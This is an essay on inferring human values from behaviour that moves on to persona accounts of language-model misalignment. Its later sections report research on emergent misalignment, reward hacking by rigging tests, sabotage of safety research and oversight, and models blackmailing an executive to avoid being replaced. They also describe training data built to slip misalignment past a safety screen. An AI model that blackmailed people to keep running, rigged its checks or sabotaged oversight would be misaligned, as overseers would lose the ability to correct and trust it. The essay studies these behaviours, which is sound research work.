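Many different pairs of p and R give the same π. Here are three for the driver:

- She is perfectly rational. Driving at 45 when late and at 30 when on time are each worth 1 to her, anything else is worth 0, and she always picks the action worth most.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. Those same actions are worth −1 to her, anything else is worth 0, and she always picks the action worth least.
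- She has no preferences. Every action is worth 0, and she drives as she does for no reason, much as a clock strikes the hour.

All three explanations predict the same speed on every journey, but they imply very different things about how a machine should help the driver. If she is rational, it should speed when she is late. If she is anti-rational, it should do almost anything else, and under the third explanation it need do nothing. Her friends would give a fourth explanation, that she wants to get to work without hurting anyone but stops thinking clearly when she is late.

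Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the human's whole policy and can predict her perfectly, so more observation wouldn't help. Any reward function fits her behaviour, given a suitable planner. They measure the possible damage by regret, which is how far the machine's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done for her real reward function. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret could be at least half the worst possible.

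So even a perfect imitator might be unable to infer what she wants. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it only has to repeat her behaviour, but that means it also copies her vices.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor does not settle the matter. "She wants to get to work" sounds simpler than "she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option", but any difference in simplicity is too small to decide between them.

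They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose you have the shortest program that produces a planner and reward function fitting the driver's behavior. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three readings. For the rational one, the extra lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. So each of the three is at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible explanation.

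A sensible explanation probably needs more than that, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. People disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. If the policy doesn't contain those judgements, the program has to include them separately. They state this part only as a conjecture, and the whole argument depends partly on using a "reasonable computer language", since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

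Their result about opposites is more secure and quite bad enough. Take the sensible explanation and put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The new planner does with any reward function what the old one did with its negative, so the two signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

This costs only a few symbols. Occam's razor therefore can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

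### What would break the tie

Researchers in this field usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. This is a poor model of mistakes that people make repeatedly. Suppose the driver plans her mornings badly and is late nine days out of ten. From those odds of 9 to 1, the machine would infer that she values being late above being on time by ln 9, or about 2.2, and it would make her late every day.

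In a 2019 interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell proposed a weaker assumption, which he called "minimal rationality": people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. He said it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game and was so irrational that he kept playing winning moves. But someone who always resigned when he could checkmate in one move couldn't meaningfully be said to want to win. Similarly, if people are offered a lump of coal or a thousand dollars and take the money, it would be daft to conclude that they prefer coal. A machine can start from obvious choices like these and work back to harder cases.

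This rules out the strangest readings of the driver's behavior. If you offer her a free button that gets her to work on time and in complete safety, she'll press it, so she doesn't hate everything she does. Russell didn't think he and Armstrong radically disagreed, and that seems right. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree. They conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which nobody learns from observation alone. The assumption that people are minimally rational is one of these.

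The assumption helps least when behavior might reflect a vice. For a driver, weighing ten minutes against a one-in-a-million chance of killing a child isn't an obvious choice, and people are notoriously bad at judging small probabilities. So we can infer from the assumption that she wants to arrive on time, which we already knew, but not whether she is callous or just careless.

People's feelings about what they did might show what they value when their actions don't. If a driver shakes for an hour after nearly hitting a pedestrian, she probably cares about pedestrians. Russell gives the example of a frustrated mother who slaps her ten-year-old and immediately regrets it. He thinks a machine should attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not a taste for cruelty. But regret can also mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping a slave escape, and a machine that treated guilt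 as the mark of a mistake would try to help him avoid doing it again.

A machine could also try to learn the planner along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising first attempt, which starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. Rohin Shah and colleagues published that work in 2019. They found that learning the planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations needed to learn it reduced accuracy by more than learning it improved accuracy. They concluded that machines would still need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

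### Preferences that nobody should serve

Even if a machine could read everyone's preferences perfectly, some people would want bad things. Russell conceded this, and his model shows how it causes trouble. Let w_A and w_B be the well-being of Alice and Bob, and let C be how much Alice cares about Bob. Her overall utility is then

U_A = w_A + C·w_B

If Bob cares only about himself, his utility is his own well-being, w_B. A machine that maximises the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities gives w_B a weight of 1 + C, where C is the weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being. When C is positive, the machine does more for Bob because Alice cares about him. But if Alice is a sadist with C = −3, the total weight is −2, and the machine will make Bob miserable to please her.

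Russell called such preferences "negative altruism". The economist John Harsanyi had argued that they should be left out of the total because goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Russell agreed that the designers could reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" here.

Envy is more common than sadism. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell proposed to "zero out" pride and envy along with sadism. He was more hesitant in the book, partly because pride and envy might be essential to self-esteem and partly because envy is hard to separate from caring.

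A small calculation shows how hard. Suppose Alice gives Bob's well-being half the weight of her own, but she also loses a quarter of a point for every point by which he is ahead of her, and gains as much when he is behind. Her utility is

w_A + 0.5w_B − 0.25(w_B − w_A) = 1.25(w_A + 0.2w_B)

The factor of 1.25 doesn't change which option she likes best, so she will make exactly the same choices as a woman who is never envious and gives Bob a weight of 0.2. If the machine deletes the envy, Bob should get a weight of 0.5 from the first woman and 0.2 from the second, but their choices don't show which woman is which. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here within the preferences themselves, even though both women are perfectly rational.

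In his earlier article, Russell wondered whether machines could avoid corruption without their designers deciding in advance which values to allow, since any such list would reflect a particular culture. He suggested a Kantian test: a reward function that gives no weight to other people is self-defeating, because if everyone had one, nobody would get much reward. This rules out the values of sadists and completely selfish people. It seems to allow those of a zealot who wants everyone to live under his religion for the good of their souls, since he would be delighted if everyone else wanted the same.

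### Asking a wiser version of the person

If people as they are give poor evidence of what is worth wanting, a machine could try to work out what they would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. He began with an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. You pick box A because you guess the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so in a clear sense you want B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to apply this idea to humanity as a whole. It would work out what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we would like to be, and it would act on those wishes where they agreed.

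This would correct the driver if she speeds out of ignorance or wishes she were more patient. But if she knows the risk and is satisfied with her character, it might leave her as she is, and the machine would have to rely on other people's wishes differing from hers.

In 2012 Christiano described a more definite procedure, which he called indirect normativity. It defines the AI's goal as whatever a simulated person in a virtual room would eventually write down, given an immensely powerful computer and as long as she likes to think. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI only needs good guesses about how it would end, just as a mathematician can know a lot about a number without working out its digits.

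Wei Dai suggested in 2018 that people idealised in this way could protect an AI from human safety problems. They would live in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, where nobody could manipulate them and nothing strange would happen before they were ready. The AI's ultimate goal would be defined in terms of what these idealised people would conclude. At first, the AI would use real people as a convenient source of hints about those conclusions, but it could stop listening to them if they became corrupt.

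Another researcher replied that he would often trust people who were in a situation over idealised people who reasoned about it from a safe distance. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners but quickly changed his mind when he tried it. An idealised Hitchens who only reasoned about it might never have done so. Christiano answered that the idealised person chooses the conditions of reflection. If she thinks an experience would improve her views, she can have it, even if it would be impractical for the rest of us. The other researcher withdrew the objection.

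Christiano's reply deals with Hitchens, who was willing to be waterboarded, but it is weaker for someone who doesn't see what he is missing. A fanatic who could choose any conditions for his reflection might choose a thousand years with his favourite preacher. The unimproved person still makes the first choice, and everything afterwards depends on it. Christiano also accepted that idealisation might break the person in other ways. The idealised person might conclude that she was in a simulation and behave differently, or start looking after herself instead of the real person she was supposed to speak for.

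Dai's version has another drawback. He thought the AI should resist attempts by real people to change its ultimate goal, because they might be corrupt in a way it couldn't yet detect. But it would resist honest people too. If its designers had made a mistake in defining the idealised humans and tried to correct it, the AI might treat their corrections as signs of corruption.

### Keeping people out of the machine

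All the approaches so far require the AI to know a great deal about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked whether an AI without that knowledge would be safer. They used "human models" to mean any model of what people want, approve of or do, so their doubts covered preference inference and approval-directed agents as well as imitation.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagined an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and its designs look good. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, these results are decent evidence that the designs are good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have found designs that merely look good, much as a student who has revised from past exam papers can get a high mark without knowing much of the subject. Withholding knowledge of people doesn't completely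 solve this problem, because engineers who reject the designs they dislike and fix the AI each time will slowly select for one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was much weaker than when the AI models people.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. An AI with a good model of people is already close to one that can manipulate them. If a programmer gets a sign wrong in the objective, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one meant to give people what they want may give them what they most dread. Armstrong and Mindermann found that such a change of sign adds little complexity in theory, but in practice it could do great harm. Kumar and Garrabrant added that detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer, and that they might contain unexpected agents, though they thought human models made this last risk only slightly greater.

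Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that keeping information about humans out of an AI has serious drawbacks. It's hard to say what a good transport system is without mentioning passengers, and an explicit description of a task tends to leave out things people care about. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video, but companies have since trained their most capable systems largely on human text.

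An AI without human models also does nothing to correct human vices. If such an AI were extremely good at building things atom by atom, its owners would still decide what it built. They would be as envious and impatient as before, but far more powerful. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it isn't obvious how giving people such a machine would lead to a good future.

No method can separate people's vices from their values unless someone supplies a judgement about which human failings are mistakes and which wants don't deserve help. Some of these judgements are much shorter than a complete list of human values, and nearly everyone already accepts them. "People will usually take the thousand dollars" would rule out the interpretation that a driver hates everything she does, and "ignore the pleasure of hurting someone" would stop a machine from serving a sadist. But these judgements don't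 settle how much danger a person may impose on her neighbours to get to work by nine, and decent people who have thought carefully about that still disagree.

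## Persona accounts of risk in language models

Companies trained AI on human text, against Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion, and turned the resulting language models into assistants. Persona accounts attribute some of the assistants' misbehaviour to the characters the models learned to produce during training.

### How a text predictor comes to play a character

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, as GPT-3 did. Suppose the text is a letter from a landlord who wants a tenant out but can't legally evict her. The network can predict the next sentence better if it represents what he wants, how much law he knows, and whether he would be willing to turn off her heating. A network that predicts a vast number of documents well can produce a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science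 fiction.

A pretrained model can already work as a crude assistant. Developers give it a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" that ends where the Assistant's reply should begin, and the model continues the text. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust the model to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless.

The idea that this produces a character is a few years old. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued, in *Language Models as Agent Models*, that predicting text well involves inferring the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. The same year a pseudonymous writer called janus published *Simulators*, an essay that compared a language model to the laws of physics. The laws don't want anything, though some of the things that obey them do. In February 2026 Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gave the idea a name and a more definite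 form. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

According to the persona selection model, pretraining leaves a network with a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example, a prompt paired with a response, is evidence that updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, as in Cohen's imitator, where the candidates were programs. A persona gains probability if it was more likely than the average persona to give that response to that prompt. Several personas can remain probable after post-training, so the Assistant can differ between conversations, and a prompt can shift the distribution further. Anthropic's researchers also claim that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves, but not that they determine everything.

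### One piece of insecure code

Suppose that after pretraining the Assistant has a 5% chance of being malicious and a 95% chance of being helpful. A training example then shows it answering an ordinary request for a login page with code that lets attackers steal the passwords. A malicious persona would write such code with probability 0.3, and a helpful one, by accident, with probability 0.01. The new probability that the Assistant is malicious is

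(0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.015 / 0.0245 ≈ 0.61

A single example has raised the probability that the Assistant is a malicious character from 5% to about 61%, and a second would raise it to about 98%. Malicious characters also tend to lie and to want power, so the Assistant becomes more likely to do both, even though the example was only about a login page.

Suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. If both personas would comply equally often, the example is no evidence about which one the Assistant is, and the probability stays at 5%. Developers use this effect in inoculation prompting, which means explicitly asking for the unwanted behavior during training. Anthropic compares it to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. When its researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks,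 Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but it did neither when they asked for the cheating during training.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this kind of spread in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* recounts that, when asked about other things, the retrained models encouraged users to harm themselves, stated that AI should enslave humans, and produced rampant sexism. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they had described the experiment to a group of experts, who didn't predict the result.

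The experts' surprise counts slightly against the persona account, which was already three years old. It's easy to say afterwards that a villain would write insecure code. The inoculation result is better evidence for the account, because if insecure code simply damaged the network, it should do so whether or not the user had asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one subtly wrong and one obviously wrong. They then gave the retrained models 44 test prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on insecure code gave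 such answers 17.7% of the time, and models trained on subtly wrong health advice did so 61.5% of the time. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

Safety training gave GPT-4o little protection, since a version without it became about as misaligned. The researchers also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. This too produced broad misalignment. Because a reward is only a number and contains no description of a villain, the result suggests that the network already had a villainous persona it could adopt.

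These results also show that the Bayesian rule describes training only loosely. Suppose the malicious persona writes secure code with probability 0.7 and the helpful one with probability 0.99. About ten secure examples would then cancel one insecure example, so undoing 6,000 insecure examples should take nearly 60,000 secure ones. Wang and colleagues needed about 120, which brought the rate down from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training evidently doesn't weigh all examples equally, and the latest seem to count for far more.

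With my toy numbers, the Assistant would also switch almost completely from helpful to malicious once more than about 9% of a large dataset was bad. In the experiment the change was gradual. With 25% bad health advice the rate was 5.8%, and even with 75% insecure code it was only 0.7%. The rule is decent for predicting the direction in which a model's character will change, but poor for predicting the size of the change.

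Some explanations don't mention characters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a network can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and more efficient solution. This is compatible with the persona account, on which the general solution should be efficient because the network learned to produce nasty characters in pretraining and can reuse them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a network's internal activity on the test questions before the bad training helps to predict how it will score on them afterwards. The training therefore draws on something already in the network, though this need not be a character.

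Some of the effect may also come from how researchers measure it. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, showed "misalignment" by the usual method even after training on several harmless real-world datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the method had counted several kinds of response that it shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader and checked samples by hand, so their figures are probably more reliable than most.

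### Looking for the character inside the network

If training selects a persona, the network's activity should contain some trace of it. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the first one's activity into a small number of active "features". Their autoencoder had about 2.1 million features to draw from. Researchers work out what a feature represents by finding the text that activates it most strongly.

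The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then added each feature to the original model's activity, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded mainly to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better. The change in this feature alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

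This is the most persuasive evidence for the persona account, because the behaviour changed when the experimenters changed the feature. But the character is more complicated than the one in my example. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire, such as joke advice and descriptions of what not to do. A model that tells a user never to see a doctor may be continuing text in the voice of a comedian rather than a poisoner. Steering with the toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any retrained model's misbehaviour.

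Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes working in the other direction, from a trait to the activity behind it. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to show its opposite, and subtracted:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

"Persona Vectors" (2025) identifies directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. It tests three traits, evil, flattery and making things up, in two small open models. Adding the evil vector to a model's activations made it talk about unethical acts. Training a model on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits, even though the answers contained nothing malicious.

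The researchers also used the vectors as a remedy. They added the evil vector while training on bad data and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already made the network behave in an evil way, training did not have to change the network's own character to fit the data. Asking for insecure code works similarly, because the request accounts for the bad behaviour. Training without the added vector and then subtracting it from the trained model also worked, but made the model less capable.

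Persona vectors could also identify conversations that would make a model worse if it trained on them, including some that another language model had judged harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. This result is a problem for the school-play analogy, in which acting a part is supposed to make bad behaviour harmless.

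### What the models read about AI

The Assistant is an AI, and the network that produces it was trained on a great deal of text about AIs. Much of that text is about HAL 9000, the Terminator or the schemes that safety researchers worry about. If the network predicts that AIs scheme, it may produce an Assistant that schemes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first version got ordinary text. The second got text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about evil robots. The third got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behaved badly when facing high-stakes decisions, and the fourth got the same mix except that the AIs behaved well.

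They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the new system follow the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. This is how often each model chose the bad action:

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
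|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good AIs had a large effect, which carried over to situations the stories hadn't covered. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% could both come from a small model that can barely predict what the Assistant would do. The extra documents about bad AIs made no difference on the other questions.

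All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the one with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model that had read extra stories about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a network has learned to represent it clearly. They may be right, but the simple idea that models become what they read about would not have predicted this result. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, because each run was expensive, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

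### Which misbehaviour comes from people?

A model's flaw may resemble a human one, but that alone doesn't show that the model got it from people. Human text contains examples of every vice, so the persona account makes it easy to attribute any failure to human influence.

Popular errors are a fairly clear case of an inherited flaw. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Larger models of that time were generally less truthful on these questions, although they did better on ordinary trivia. As a model gets better at predicting human text, it also gets better at predicting human mistakes. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because most of those models had not been trained as assistants.

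Moral biases are less clear. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published a study in the journal *PNAS* that gave the same moral dilemmas to people and to language models. People tend to judge harm by action more severely than equal harm by inaction, and the models did so more strongly. This looks like a human bias that copying has enlarged. But most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so rephrasing a dilemma could reverse their advice. People didn't do that. When the researchers compared models with and without post-training, both biases seemed to come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. So a model can share a bias with us and still have got most of it from somewhere else. (When the dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.)

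Another failure resembles an employee's loyalty to their company. Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview with Evans describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble is to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The bias could come from text by people who promote their own companies, or from something in post-training that favoured Anthropic, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

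The most famous case comes from the 2025 blackmail experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which researchers put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the AI that afternoon. In the main version, the AI was also told to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the replacement had the same goals as the AI, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. With no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed him.

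The researchers had written the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the only way out, and had revised them to make bad behaviour more likely. The resulting scenario resembles a thriller, with a guilty secret, a deadline and a hero who has nobody to call, and anyone who has read a few thrillers could guess that blackmail comes next. In a further test, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only giving its examiners the drama they wanted. The model could still have been acting as a character in a thriller would, because such characters also believe their situation is real.

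A later paper, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this explanation. It attributes the behaviour mostly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training rather than to training that accidentally rewarded it. Almost all of the safety training was ordinary chat, without email or other tools, so in the blackmail scenario Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

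The remedies fit this explanation too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they trained Claude on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. That lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

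The Bayesian rule would suggest this. Even a schemer will often pass up a chance to blackmail someone, so a refusal is weak evidence of good character. A schemer is less likely to explain at length, without prompting, why blackmail would be wrong. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, worked about as well as the best of the imitation tests.

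Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude's expectations about AIs probably came from science fiction, but they didn't trace the blackmail to particular stories, and their evidence for this source is weaker than their evidence for the gap in training. If they're right about both, it's hard to say whether the flaw is human. Blackmail is a human crime and people wrote the stories, but a novelist who invents a murderous computer usually doesn't want to murder anyone. The model would have inherited our fears about machines rather than the writers' own dispositions.

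Science fiction also can't explain everything that agents get wrong. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code, assisted with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Few films are about computers that mislabel material, but a dishonest or overzealous clerk might do any of these things.

### What personas leave out

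A model can also learn to cheat because training rewards cheating. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by rigging the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. If rigged tests earn a reward, training will strengthen whatever produced them. This explanation doesn't require a dishonest character, and a system that had never seen human text could learn to cheat in the same way.

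The persona account is more useful for explaining how cheating on code then spreads to other behaviour, though the spread varies. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers to the 44 test prompts, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude even expressed a desire to rule the world. It isn't clear why the two results differ so much.

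Giving a model a better character beforehand doesn't seem to prevent misalignment from spreading. Tice and colleagues found that their stories about good AIs did not protect against emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure for synthetic documents when the misalignment comes from reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their own methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it.

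The Bayesian rule helps to explain this. Suppose good stories cut the chance of a malicious Assistant from 5% to 0.5%, and each example of unrequested insecure code multiplies the odds by 30. One example then raises the chance to 13%, and a second raises it to 82%. The first example alone more than cancels the effect of the stories, so developers who reward cheating thousands of times can't expect such stories to keep the Assistant from becoming malicious.

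Language models sometimes behave unlike any person. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, began its answer by denying it, and then apologised and reversed itself. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the network was combining two ideas about the Assistant, that it knows arithmetic and that it says no to questions that look like tricks. They compare this to an actor following contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the persona account and strange behaviour is explained as bad acting, it's hard to see what would count against the account.

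Models' written reasoning has provided some evidence for the persona account. After training that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" where it had previously referred to ChatGPT. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Further training could also turn the reasoning into a private shorthand that no person in the pretraining text used, and it isn't clear what the persona account predicts about that.

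The most important uncertainty, which Anthropic leaves open, is whether anything other than the Assistant has goals. On one view, the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the opposite view, the network is more like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals.

An intermediate case is also possible. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for keeping people talking. The network might learn several friendly personas and switch to another whenever the user seems bored. None of these personas would have the goal of keeping users talking, and each might answer honestly if asked, but the system as a whole would act as if it had that goal. Even a careful examination of the Assistant's character could miss this.

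One experiment shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide Claude's next task. Heads means a probability puzzle, which Claude tends to choose when it can, and tails means a request to help poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the *user's* text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, the pretrained model it came from typically gave each side about 50%.

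After post-training, the model was no longer just predicting how coins land. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may leak into every character the network produces. The coin toss result is consistent with both explanations.

The answer could also change as training changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing only against itself, so rewards can train a system to pursue a goal very effectively without giving it a human character. Today's assistants are first trained on human text, which makes it easy for post-training to reuse a persona learned from that text. But post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Anthropic expects it to keep growing. Its researchers don't know how much longer a theory about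 characters will describe the models that result.

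## What the earlier arguments foresaw and what they missed

Forerunners of the persona account are easy to find if any warning that machines may copy our faults counts, because such a warning fits almost anything that goes wrong with a model trained on human text. A stricter test is whether an earlier argument shares the persona account's source of harm, mechanism or remedy. Vinge identified the source in 1993, when he worried that human competitiveness would carry over into a superhuman mind. He didn't identify the mechanism, because he was thinking of amplified human brains, not of programs trained on human text.

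The earlier debate may also have anticipated the persona selection model without influencing it. Anthropic does not claim that the model is original, but the earliest precursors it lists date from 2022. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to janus's 2022 essay and to Anthropic's account. They name no forerunners from the debate about copying humans. Citations are an imperfect guide to influence, since people pick up ideas without remembering where. At least one person took part in both discussions: Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term mesa-optimizer in 2019, also co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which is on Anthropic's list.

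The old safety writing may have influenced the models more than it influenced the theory. Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model continue. They didn't specify the goal, and Claude wrote that it was making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. The researchers think it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal, so the idea probably came from text about dangerous AIs.

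### Ambition and resentment

Anthropic expects dangerous behaviour in AI assistants to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. Dai had raised the same source of harm when he asked Cohen about imitations of ambitious managers.

The mechanism is only partly the same. Dai worried about ambition that people had but never showed at the keyboard. A language model can acquire an ambitious character even if everyone who wrote its post-training examples was modest, because it learned to produce ambitious characters during pretraining. Vetting the people who write the examples would therefore help less than it would have helped Cohen.

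Resentment is a closer match. According to Anthropic, a network may represent the Assistant as believing that people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to. The network might then produce an Assistant that sabotages its developer in revenge. This could happen whether or not the Assistant is conscious, so the researchers recommend generally treating it as if it had moral status. Cohen proposed much the same remedy in 2019, when he argued that imitations with manageable work and pretty happy lives would be unlikely to rebel. The researchers also warn, as Cohen did not, that if developers simply train the Assistant to deny that it deserves any consideration, the network may represent it as lying, perhaps under duress, and as resenting this.

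### From household numbers to personas

In Cohen's imitator, a household's number preceded each item, so operators could choose whom the machine imitated. Developers of language models arrived at a similar method, which also uses the opening text to determine whose behaviour the model imitates. According to Anthropic, researchers in 2021 made a crude assistant by showing a pretrained model fourteen conversations in which an Assistant was helpful, followed by the user's request.

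But Cohen's "[2]" referred to particular people whose behaviour was on record. The word "Assistant" doesn't refer to any such person, so the network has to infer what the Assistant is like from all its training text.

Minder and colleagues tried to give the Assistant a record of its own before post-training. They inserted a short first-person comment into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining collection, choosing half harmful and half harmless documents by volume of text. Each comment reacted to its document in line with a written list of values. A special marker came before each comment and later introduced the Assistant's replies in conversations. When post-training began, the network had therefore seen more than 50 million examples of how the speaker behind that marker responded to a document.

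They compared this with adding the same comments only near the end of pretraining. Models that saw the comments from the beginning followed the written values more faithfully. They also made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, while adding the comments late did not improve these choices. On these dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Adding the comments late worked at least as well for resisting users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

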